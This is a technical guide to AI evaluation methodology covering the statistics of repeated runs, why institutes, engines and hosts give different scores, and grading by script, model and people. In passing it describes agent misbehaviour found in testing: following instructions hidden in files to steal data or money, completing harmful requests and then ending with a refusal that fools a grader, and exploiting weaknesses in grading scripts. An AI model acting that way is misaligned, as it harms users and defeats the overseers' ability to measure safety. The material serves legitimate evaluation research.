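An evaluator who can make 500 attempts could run 500 items once or 100 items five times each. With the variances from the earlier example, the standard error is 2.2 points in the first case and 4.1 in the second. As long as more items are available at no extra cost, adding an item is always better than repeating one.

The usual formula for the standard error assumes that items are independent. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the true standard error was three times what the formula gives. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports a similar effect for mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a score was 2.6 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.1 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. An evaluator who can't run the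 whole test should therefore take a few items from every source, such as a passage or template.

Good new items are often expensive, because somebody has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs per item in that case:

best k = √(within-item variance / between-item variance × cost of a new item / cost of a run)

If an item costs $300 to write and a run costs $6, the best k is about 6 with the variances in the example. If the evaluator will use the same items on ten models, each model's share of the writing cost is $30 per item, and two runs per item are enough. The exact number matters little because precision changes slowly around the best value.

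Even unlimited repetition of the programming problems that Zhou and colleagues used would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model, because about 80% of the problems were solved in either all five runs or none. They recommend a pilot of two or three runs to estimate both variances, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems unless the pilot gives a reason to repeat. They tested single replies at a fairly low temperature, so agents may well benefit more from repetition.

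When the aim is instead to compare two organisations, or two versions of a model, on a fixed test, the evaluator should run every item and use the remaining budget for repeats. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a power analysis, such as the calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues, to check whether a test is large enough for its purpose. If detecting a one-point difference takes 36 runs and the budget covers only five, the evaluator should not make claims about one-point differences. Measures of consistency need repeats however many items the test has.

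Items don't all need the same number of repeats. An item that the model always solves adds no noise to the average score, while one that it solves half the time adds the most. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a method that keeps every item in the test but uses a short pilot to decide which ones to repeat more often. The pilot can mislead, because an item that the model solves half the time will still give the same result on three out of three runs a quarter of the time. The paper cites earlier work in which a small pilot made unequal repeats less efficient than equal ones, so its method pools evidence across items before allocating the repeats. An evaluator without software for this should probably repeat every item the same number of times.

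## Whether different organisations get the same result from the same test

Chance alone can make two organisations' scores on the same test differ. But people who have run the same test in more than one place have often found much larger differences, many of them caused by details that the test's instructions left out.

### The 2024 pilot by three institutes

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, to learn how to test models jointly. Technical staff met every week, wrote down their settings and prompts, and used both Inspect and Moonshot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published the results.

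Two of the tests, GSM8K and SQuAD2.0, allow a comparison. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0 consists of reading comprehension questions, some of which the passage doesn't answer. The scores are percentages.

| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four solved examples |
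| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | No change | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | No change | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the replies together, and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted answers and how long they allowed replies to be. Correcting these differences raised Singapore's score to 96.2%. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so Singapore's failures fell from about 133 to 50, which means more than 60% of the original failures came from the procedure rather than the model.

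The first gap between Singapore and the US was far too large to be due to chance. The ± figures match the standard errors for one run over 1,319 problems, and the same formula gives about 0.8 points for Singapore's first score. The standard error of the gap was therefore about 1 point, and the gap was almost seven times that.

The remaining gap between the UK and the US is harder to interpret. It is 1.6 points, with a standard error of

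√(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.8 points,

so it is about two standard errors. With three institutes there are three gaps to look at, and chance would make at least one of them this large about one time in ten. But the UK apparently used a different set of solved examples, which could also explain it.

Results for each item would allow a sharper test, because both institutes used the same problems. The US score corresponds to about 1,271 right answers and the UK score to about 1,250. Let b be the number of problems that only the US run got right, and c the number that only the UK run got right. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, divides the difference between them by its standard error:

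z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If the 48 problems the model failed in the US run were all among those it failed in the UK run, b would be 21, c would be 0 and z would be 4.6, which is very strong evidence of a real difference. If the two runs had no failures in common, b would be 69, c would be 48 and z would be only 1.9. The published totals don't show how many failures the runs shared, so z can't be calculated exactly. It is probably well above 1.9, since some problems are hard for a model whatever examples it sees.

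The SQuAD2.0 scores differ because the institutes deliberately used different prompts, to see how much prompting mattered, and the US spent extra time improving its prompt. The US and UK scores differ by 9.4 points, or about 19 standard errors. This shows that prompting can matter a great deal, but not which part of the prompt made the difference, because the US changed both the instructions and the reasoning. If each institute had run all three prompts, the scores would have shown how much of the gap came from the prompts. The institutes suggested reporting the spread of scores across several prompts.

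The pilot's conditions favoured agreement because the tests were simple, the model was open and the staff talked every week. When organisations work separately or test agents, their results can differ for more reasons, and they are less likely to notice.

### Comparisons since the pilot

Since then, there appears to be no published exercise in which several organisations independently ran the same test on a current model and compared the results. The Network's second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A third exercise, later that year, was about methods for testing agents. In 2026 the Network published guidance instead of running another exercise.

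The closest substitute is to compare scores that different organisations have published separately. Epoch AI did this for eight models released between 2023 and 2025, using the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch got 84.5%. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch got 84.8%. The largest difference was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant.

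The comparison is reassuring about large exaggerations but could easily have missed small ones. Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a gap had to be at least roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Those errors include variation between questions, most of which cancels when both sides use the same questions. Seven of the eight figures came from the developers, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch's. If each were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, six or more of the seven would be higher about one time in 16.

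Anthropic and Epoch AI got different results when they ran GPQA Diamond on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported 65%, while Epoch averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch suspected that the settings differed but couldn't identify how, because organisations often don't publish the prompt and temperature they used.

Scores for agents can differ much more. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports that DeepSeek scored an August 2026 version of its V4 Pro model at 87.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of tasks at a computer's command line. The testing firm Vals AI got 54.7%. The two organisations used different scaffolds, so the 33-point gap doesn't show how closely their scores would agree if they used the same one.

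### Rerunning published results

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, who created the Every Eval Ever format, reran 14 tests from HELM, Stanford's evaluation program, on three small open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B). They checked whether the score on each item matched the official one. Three of the problems they found would be hard to spot from average scores alone.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the item scores matched for each model. The test sets the temperature at 1, so the researchers expected some disagreement. If a model has a chance p of getting an item right, two independent runs agree on it with probability

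p² + (1 − p)².

If a model had a 4% chance of giving a certain result on every item, two runs would match 92% of the time. Batzner and colleagues concluded that chance could explain the mismatches, although the procedures differed slightly, as the official records kept one reply per item and the new ones kept five.

The second problem was in Entity-Matching, where a model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product. HELM builds a table of possible pairs and draws 1,000 of them using a fixed random seed, which should give everyone the same pairs. But a newer version of pandas, a common program for handling data, put the rows in a different order, so the same seed drew different pairs. Because HELM numbered the pairs by position, all 1,000 numbers matched even though every pair was different. The researchers confirmed the cause by rerunning the selection with the old version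 of pandas.

Pythia's official score was zero on a test of reasoning from written facts and rules. Its replies all began with a line break, which HELM treats as the end of an answer, so the software recorded every reply as empty. In the rerun, the model gave non-empty replies and got some of them right. The results may differ because the official run used a copy of the model hosted by Together AI, while the rerun used the researchers' own copy.

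These models are old and weak, but neither the pandas fault nor the cut-off replies depended on that. Both problems weaken the case for a fixed procedure, because they arose even though both sides were following the same HELM recipe. To prevent the pandas fault, a specification would have to set the version of every program involved or, more simply, include the chosen items as a file.

Organisations that write their own code for the same test can get different results. In an older case, LLaMA 65B's MMLU score was 15 points lower on a public leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that ran MMLU on the same questions.

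| Model | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness | Original MMLU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7% | 48.8% | 63.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3% | 45.7% | 58.4% |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6% | 33.3% | 26.2% |

The programs used slightly different prompts and also determined the model's answer in different ways. The original code compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest. HELM required the model to write the letter, so a model got no credit if it gave some other word a higher probability. The LM Evaluation Harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, each including its letter and text.

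No fixed correction could have converted one program's scores into another's. On the Harness, LLaMA 65B scored 15 points lower but GPT-NeoX scored almost 8 points higher, and Falcon 40B ranked first instead of third. The Harness's maintainers later changed their code to match the original. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) published every prompt and reply from a new set of MMLU runs, so that anyone could look for the cause of a discrepancy.

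### The same model on different hosts

Even if two organisations use identical test code, they may get different scores because they run the model on different inference engines, the programs that load a model and produce its replies. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 200 such engines. They then ran five open models on five engines and compared the scores with those from a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers. They kept the prompts, the graphics chip and the precision the same, and set the temperature to zero.

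The largest gap was 16.6 points, on GSM8K. The researchers traced the biggest differences to two easily overlooked settings. Some engines added an extra start-of-text marker to the prompt. Ollama, an engine popular for running models on personal computers, also applied a repetition penalty. This penalty makes a model less likely to reuse words, which probably hurts it in calculations that repeat the same numbers. The last two columns show the gain from correcting each setting.

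| Model and engine | Reference score | Score on this engine | Extra marker removed | Penalty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, Ollama | 78.5% | 61.9% | +7.4 points | +11.7 points |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, LMDeploy | 78.5% | 73.5% | +4.7 points | No such penalty reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 84.2% | 74.3% | +8.3 points | +1.7 points |

Repeating the test would not have revealed the fault. All three lower scores stayed the same across 12 random seeds, so an evaluator might have concluded that the result was reliable.

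Smaller differences came from the way each engine does its arithmetic. Many engines save time by reusing calculations when prompts start with the same text. Turning this feature off in Ollama changed one model's GPQA Diamond score by 3.5 points, or seven questions. Unlike the two faulty settings, these effects did not consistently raise or lower scores, and Pape and colleagues think removing them all is impractical. Changing the engine usually left the models' ranking the same, but two models with similar scores on GPQA Diamond swapped places. Safety results also depended on the engine, with one model's vulnerability to prompts designed to bypass its safeguards varying by 8.9 points.

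The researchers applied each model's chat template themselves, which removed another common source of error. A chat template is the standard text that marks which words come from the user and which from the model. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) lists differences in chat templates, in how text is split into tokens and in default settings among the reasons engines can give different scores.

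Most evaluators rent access to a model, so they can't inspect the software that runs it. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose on commercial hosts. It set up its own copy of each of three open models, following the developer's instructions, then gave that copy and each host the same questions.

How closely hosts matched the reference copy varied widely by model. For GLM-5.2, the worst hosts scored at most half as much as the reference on difficult academic questions, because they cut off the model's replies before it had finished reasoning. For gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on a tool-use test, compared with 37% for the reference. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the reference.

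Quantisation is another possible cause, but these measurements can't isolate its effect because a host may use lower precision, a shorter output limit and a different engine all at once. Quantisation is also hard to detect from outside. According to Epoch AI, an evaluator needs a correct copy of the model, knowledge of the host's engine and control over settings such as the random seed, which not all hosts offer.

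Epoch had earlier tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 hosts, and The Decoder reported scores from about 80% to below 40%. The range was this wide partly because Epoch counted an item as wrong if the host still returned an error after several attempts. Epoch normally repeats such items until the errors are gone, so its published scores for models would not have fallen as far. But some hosts returned empty or shortened replies without reporting an error, and another evaluator could easily have counted those as the model's failures. The service that passed on Epoch's requests also didn't give one host the correct setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

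Naming the host that ran a model may not be enough to make a result reproducible. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight open models classify sentences from British political manifestos, running each sentence 100 times at temperature zero. They used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of the sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation was within hosts, so always using the same host would have removed less than half of it. On the researchers' own computers, the labels never changed.

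Developers can help by publishing scores for others to check against. The company behind the Kimi models released a tool for this, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The tool gives the official score on several tests, along with the temperature and output limit. A user who gets a much lower score with the same settings has good reason to suspect that the host is causing the difference.

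Only the developer and its chosen partners can host a closed model. Two outside evaluators who use the same host may get very similar results because the same fault affects them both.

### How to trace a disagreement

When two laboratories get scores that differ by more than chance would explain, they can usually narrow down the cause without rerunning the model if both kept full logs. They should compare the logs in the order the test produces them, because a mismatch at one step makes later comparisons misleading.

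| Step | What to compare | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Each question and its expected answer | Same item numbers but different products in Entity-Matching |
| Prompts | The full text sent to the model, with solved examples and template | Different wording of the MMLU prompts |
| Raw replies | Length, errors, and empty or unfinished replies | Pythia's empty replies; hosts that cut replies short |
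| Extraction | The answer that each program found in the reply | Part of Singapore's gap on GSM8K |
| Grading | The score that each grader gives the same answer | A correct formula marked wrong because its terms are in a different order |

Items need matching by content. A simple way is to compare hashes, which are short codes that change if any character of the text changes. Batzner and colleagues matched their HELM items by hashing the whole prompt and the expected answer. Two laboratories with different templates should hash only the question and answer, because otherwise no items would match. They can then recalculate both scores on the items they share.

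Comparing prompts can miss anything the engine adds afterwards. For instance, Ollama's extra marker would not appear in a log of what the evaluator sent. The evaluator might detect it from the host's count of input tokens, which would be one higher than expected on every item.

Length is a good first thing to compare in raw replies. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* lists output limits and reduced reasoning effort among the likely reasons for low scores on difficult questions, and both shorten replies. The worst hosts in its results produced about half as many tokens as the reference copy. It also helps to read some of the replies, especially those where one laboratory's run succeeded and the other's failed.

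Suppose laboratory A gets a score of 71 and laboratory B gets 58 on the same test. Rescoring B's saved replies with A's program separates the effect of extracting and grading answers from the effect of all earlier steps. If B's replies score 70 under A's program, extraction and grading explain 12 of the 13 points between the laboratories. The remaining point could be chance.

If a large gap remains, the laboratories should run the test again, sending the same saved prompts to the same host and changing one setting at a time. They should also try the corrections together, because the effects may overlap. For the DeepSeek model on Ollama, the two corrections raised the score by 7.4 and 11.7 points when applied separately. Their sum, about 19 points, is larger than the original gap of 16.6.

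To check whether a correction has resolved a disagreement, the laboratories should rerun every item or a random sample of them. Rerunning only the items on which they disagreed costs less, but it can make a useless correction look effective. Suppose the model has an even chance of succeeding on an item, and it succeeded in laboratory A's run but failed in laboratory B's. If B reruns the item, the model will succeed half the time, matching A's result, even if B has changed nothing.

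An evaluator working alone can compare its results only with published scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests two to five items for early experiments, which is enough to reveal a broken set-up but not a degraded model. If a host's faults had reduced a model's score from 80% to 60%, the model would still get at least four out of five items right about a third of the time. Fifty items would usually be enough to notice a drop that large.

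Published scores can also bias the search for faults. An evaluator who investigates only when a score looks too low, and stops once it matches the published one, will miss any fault that makes the score too high. Two laboratories should therefore apply the same checks to both sets of logs and correct every fault they find, even if a correction widens the gap between their scores.

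## Grading answers by script, by model and by people

Two laboratories that use the same items, prompts and hosts can still report different scores for the same replies if they grade them differently. A script, a language model or people can grade the replies, and many evaluations combine these methods.

| | Script | Language model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can judge | Answers with a fixed form, code that tests can run, the state an agent leaves behind | Free text, explanations, records of an agent's steps | Anything the graders are qualified to judge |
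| Cost | Writing the script, then almost nothing per reply | A model call per reply, plus people's labels to check it | The graders' time for every reply |
| Consistency | Same verdict every time | Can vary between repeats and between versions | Varies between graders |
| Typical errors | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form, accepts faulty work that the tests don't cover | Misreads the task, overlooks partial failures, favours its own text | Graders read an ambiguous rubric differently |

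According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, members of the public who compare chatbots' answers may prefer long or assertive ones to accurate ones. Experts are better graders, but they are too slow and expensive for continuous testing, so evaluators mostly use them to check cheaper methods.

Some work still needs expert graders, because a script could hardly judge something like a research plan. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the results to the standard Epoch expects of people. The best models scored 65% on average. The researchers found that these tests took more work than most standard benchmarks.

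### What a script can check

Exact match compares an answer with the expected one character by character. It suits multiple-choice questions, but it would reject 3+2x as the taxi fare when the expected answer is 2x+3. Scripts usually remove differences in spacing and capital letters before comparing, and a script for algebra could also simplify both formulas so that they match.

For longer texts, some scripts measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer. ROUGE, for example, counts the words and phrases the two share. But "the drug is not safe for children" contains every word of "the drug is safe for children", so a dangerously wrong summary can score well.

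Unit tests are short programs that run the model's code and check what it does. In SWE-bench, a fix succeeds if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. Tests can be too strict, for instance if they require a function name that isn't in the task description, or so loose that a faulty fix passes.

A script can grade an agent by checking the final state, such as whether a refund appears in the shop's database. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* warns about tasks that don't say where to save a file when the script checks only one location, because the result then depends on whether the agent guesses that location.

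A final state also shows little about how the agent reached it. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that carried out a harmful request and then ended with a refusal. A script that read only the last message would count these agents as safe. A check of the final state would catch a fraudulent payment, but it could miss an agent that looked up somebody's private messages and changed nothing. Agents can also exploit weaknesses in a script to pass without doing the task.

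The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate grading can distort a test, because evaluators gradually shift to measuring whatever a machine can score easily. For example, a school that wants a good algebra tutor may care more about clear explanations but end up measuring right answers because a script can check them.

### How a model grader reaches a verdict

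Suppose the school asks model M to explain to a 12-year-old why the fare is 2x+3. The evaluator first writes a rubric, ideally with a teacher. A reply might earn 2 points if it explains both the fixed charge and the charge per kilometre, 1 point if it explains only one, and 0 otherwise.

The evaluation software then builds a grading prompt from the question, the rubric and M's reply. The prompt tells the grading model to compare the reply with each criterion and end with a line containing only the score. The software finds that line and records the number, a step called parsing.

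The evaluation needs a separate rule for grader replies that the software can't parse. If a reply ends with "1 or 2 points", for example, the software can ask the grader again or pass the reply to a person. Recording a zero would penalise M for the grader's mistake.

A grader can compare two replies and choose the better one instead of scoring each separately. The evaluator then doesn't have to define each score level, but learns only which reply is better, and both may be bad. The evaluator should present each pair in both orders, because some graders favour whichever reply comes first.

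A grader's verdict can change when it grades the same reply again. One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the grader gives it, as *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* does. If the grader gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the reply gets 4.4. This requires access to the grader's probabilities, which not every host provides.

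### Checking a grader against people

Before relying on a model grader, the evaluator should compare its verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample of replies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most important procedural differences between human and automated grading. The people should label the replies without seeing the grader's verdicts, which could influence their own.

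The overall rate of agreement can be misleading. If only 6% of the replies are good, a grader that fails everything agrees with people 94% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report two rates separately: the share of good replies that the grader passes and the share of bad replies that it passes. They can also use Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

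A grader that fails everything has a kappa of 0, however many bad replies there are.

The sample needs enough of both good and bad replies. If it contains 60 bad replies and the grader passes 12 of them, the grader's estimated rate of passing bad replies is 20%, but the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. When good replies are rare, a random sample of ordinary size may contain only a handful, so the evaluator will learn very little about how often the grader rejects them.

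### The 2025 exercise on fraud and data leakage

The largest published comparison between institutes comes from the Network's third joint exercise, in 2025. One strand tested agents on cybersecurity. In the other, which Singapore led, eight national institutes and the European Commission studied fraud and leaks of sensitive information to find out how safely agents behave and how well model graders can judge that behaviour.

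The institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks, the user asked directly for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user made an ordinary request, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were ordinary requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely, for example by posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

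Singapore used Moonshot to run two agents on every task. Agent A used a larger closed model and agent B a smaller open one. Two other models, C and D, graded the full record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. People then graded the same attempts, about 2,800 in all.

Human graders passed agent A on 46% of tasks on average and agent B on 23%. Depending on the language, grader C disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and grader D on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. These figures exclude attempts that the human graders could not judge. The chapter on Mandarin reports disagreement of up to 65% on leakage tasks, apparently because it includes those attempts.

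In Telugu, the two model graders disagreed with people on 35% to 40% of attempts. A grader that failed every attempt without reading it would have disagreed on only about a quarter, because people passed about a third of agent A's attempts and a seventh of agent B's.

Seah and colleagues identified several reasons for the disagreements. Sometimes the model graders misunderstood the request, as when they treated an instruction to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but a model grader might pass it because the agent hadn't finished. Sometimes a grader contradicted its own reasoning by writing that the agent had started the task and then classifying the result as an outright refusal. Grader D also marked one harmful attempt in English as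 a failure but passed its Telugu counterpart.

The model graders were usually more lenient than people, although both graders were stricter than people in Mandarin. Whether they were more lenient or stricter also depended on the kind of task. Japan's institute compared one model grader's verdicts on the English tasks with labels from its own staff. The table shows the share of attempts that passed, with totals calculated from the number of tasks of each kind.

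| Kind of task | Tasks | Agent A, people | Agent A, model grader | Agent B, people | Agent B, model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 49% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Hidden instruction | 38 | 66% | 26% | 8% | 13% |
| Ordinary request with a risk | 25 | 68% | 68% | 28% | 72% |
| All tasks | 156 | 56% | 56% | 26% | 46% |

The model grader gave agent A the same total as people did, but only because it passed 15 more attempts of one kind and 15 fewer of another. An evaluator who checked only the total would have concluded that the grader was accurate. For agent B, most of the grader's errors were in the agent's favour, and they raised its score by 20 points. Agent A therefore led by 30 points when people graded the attempts, but by only 10 when the model did.

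Human annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other. They debated whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, and whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. When an attempt was unclear, some chose pass or fail while others marked it as impossible to judge. On the 25 English tasks with ordinary requests, agent B's pass rate is 28% in Japan's chapter and 12% in Australia's, a difference of four tasks. A likely reason is that annotators judged the same attempts differently. Each language had its own annotators, so some of the apparent differences in safety between languages may also come from differences in grading.

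The grading prompt caused some of the trouble. Its first version listed only ways to fail, so Seah and colleagues rewrote it to define passing as well. Under the new version, each grader still had to identify the kind of task as well as judge the agent's behaviour. Because the evaluators already knew the kind of task, France's institute wrote a version that covered only the behaviour and whether any tools had failed. The institute tried this prompt on a full run with another model as a proof of concept, but didn't measure whether it reduced the graders' disagreement with people. It probably would have helped where graders had mistaken a harmful request for a harmless one.

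### Why scores from different graders don't compare

Suppose 40% of a model's replies are good. Laboratory A's grader passes 95% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. Laboratory B's is stricter and passes 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones. If t is the true share of good replies, s the share of good replies that the grader passes and f the share of bad replies that it passes, then

reported score = s × t + f × (1 − t).

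Laboratory A reports 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 50%. Laboratory B reports 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 39%. The 11-point gap comes entirely from the graders.

The ranking of two models can also be wrong. If laboratory B tests a better model, one that gives good replies 50% of the time, it reports 47.5%, which is lower than laboratory A's score for the worse model.

Using one grader for both models gives the right ranking if its error rates are the same for both. The measured gap is still too small, because the grader multiplies every true difference by s − f. Laboratory A's grader would shrink a true lead of 10 points to 7.5.

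If the laboratories know their graders' error rates, they can solve the equation for t:

t = (reported score − f) / (s − f)

Laboratory A gets (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 40%, and laboratory B gets (0.39 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 40%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction makes the score less precise. Suppose laboratory A grades 1,000 replies by model and estimates the grading model's error rates from 100 that people have labelled, 40 good and 60 bad. The corrected score has a standard error of about 5 points. If those 100 replies were a random sample, reporting the share that people passed would have been just as precise. The correction saves work only if the laboratory measures the error rates once, on a large sample, and reuses them when it evaluates later models.

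### Combining a few human labels with many model verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests for improving the reliability of model grading, makes better use of a small set of labels. The evaluator takes the grader's average over a large set of replies, then corrects it by the average difference between people's verdicts and the grader's on a smaller random sample:

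estimate = grader's pass rate on the large set + average of (person's verdict − grader's verdict) on the labelled sample

Suppose laboratory A's grader passes 50% of 1,000 replies. People label another 100 replies and find that the grader passed 12 bad ones and failed 2 good ones. Its pass rate on this sample is 10 points too high, so the corrected pass rate is 40%, with a standard error of about 3.9 points. Without a model grader, people would have to label about 155 replies to get the same standard error. With laboratory B's more accurate grader, 100 labels would give the same precision as about 256 labels without a grader.

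A poor grader can make the estimate worse. When the true pass rate is 40%, the basic method is less precise than the human labels alone if the grader disagrees with people on more than about a quarter of replies and errs in both directions. Many disagreement rates in the joint exercise were around that level. More refined versions of the method give a weak grader less weight, but the thousand extra verdicts would then add little.

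Neither method can fix mistakes in the human labels. The correction formula becomes unreliable when a grader passes good and bad replies at similar rates, because it then divides by a number close to zero. It also assumes the grader's error rates haven't changed since they were measured. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need that assumption, but it does need a labelled sample drawn at random from the kind of replies being graded. If people label only the replies that look doubtful, or only those from last year's model, the result can be badly wrong.

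A 2026 study shows how quickly a grader's error rates can change. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural plans and animated videos, to a standard that a client would accept. Human graders compare each result with a professional's work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human graders with a model that opened the agent's and the professional's files in the relevant software. The researchers adjusted the model grader's pass threshold so that its overall pass rate on four older systems roughly matched that of the human graders, then tried the grader on two new models.

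| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model grader |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

On the older systems, the grader can't have passed more than about 3% of the bad projects, because it passed only about 3% of all projects. For GPT-5.5, even if it passed every good project, it must also have passed at least

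(17.9 − 6.25) / (100 − 6.25) ≈ 12%

of the bad ones. Its rate of false passes was therefore about four times as high, and a correction based on the older systems would have been useless. Fresh labels for GPT-5.5's projects would have revealed the problem.

The newer models' failures were probably harder to detect. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, the grader would have had to open and inspect the 3D file, and the Center for AI Safety thinks agents are still weak at operating the software needed to do this.

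The grader still ranked the systems almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The researchers conclude that it can track relative progress but can't replace people in measuring how much work AI can do. A government using the grader to estimate the share of freelance work AI could take over would have got a figure nearly three times too high for GPT-5.5.

### New versions, self-preference and panels

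Replacing the grading model changes the measurement even if the rubric stays the same. If laboratory A switched to laboratory B's grader, its score for an unchanged model would fall from 50% to 39%. Evaluators should therefore check each new version of a grader against human grades before using it.

Saving the tested models' replies makes it easier to change graders. While both versions of the grader are available, the evaluator can grade the same replies with each and publish the two scores. Once a developer retires the old version, nobody can apply it to new models, so the only way to continue the series is to regrade the old models' replies with the new version. Using an open model as the grader avoids this problem, because the evaluator can keep a copy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping the grader's logs as well as the tested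 model's, which lets later readers see why a verdict changed.

A model grader may also favour its own text. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a study from the time of GPT-4, had models score summaries from one to five, then compared the score each grader gave another source's summary with the score it gave its own. If GPT-4 gave Claude 2's summary a 2 and its own a 3, the result for Claude 2 was 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. A result of 0.5 would mean no preference. GPT-4 was also much better than two weaker models at recognising its own summaries.

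A model that scores its own text higher than other text may be biased, or its text may be better. An evaluator can test for bias by having people score the same texts without knowing who wrote them, then checking whether the model's scores exceed the human scores by more for its own texts than for others.

Self-preference distorts comparisons even when every model gets the same grader. Suppose two models each give good replies 40% of the time, and one of them grades both. It passes 95% of good replies from either model, but 30% of its own bad replies and 20% of the other model's. Its own pass rate will be 56%, and the other model's will be 50%. Letting each model grade itself, which is Inspect's default, doesn't solve this, because some models may favour their own work more than others do. A grader from a developer with no model in the comparison is safer, though it could still favour one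 model's style.

Another option is a panel of several graders that decides by majority vote. If three graders each pass 20% of bad replies and their mistakes are independent, the panel passes only about 10% of them:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If each grader also passes 95% of good replies, the panel passes 99% of them. A model with a true score of 40% would then get about 46% from the panel, instead of 50% from a single grader.

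Real graders often make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit. In the joint exercise, for example, both model graders treated the transfer from stolen accounts as harmless, so a vote between them would have produced the same error. A panel can still save time if people grade only the replies on which its members disagree. But people also need to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because shared mistakes will be among them. Two organisations that use different panels also have the same trouble comparing results as two that use different graders.

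### When a model also conducts the test

Some tools use a language model to run the conversation as well as grade it. Anthropic released one of these, Petri, as open-source software in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to test its own models, and the UK AI Security Institute used an early version when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as a model working for a company and discovering that its manager is hiding losses. A model called the auditor turns this into a scenario. It plays the manager, invents the contents of any files or emails that the tested model opens, and chooses each message based on what the tested model just did. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. Afterwards, another model, called the judge, reads the conversation and scores it for behaviours such as deception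 and flattery.

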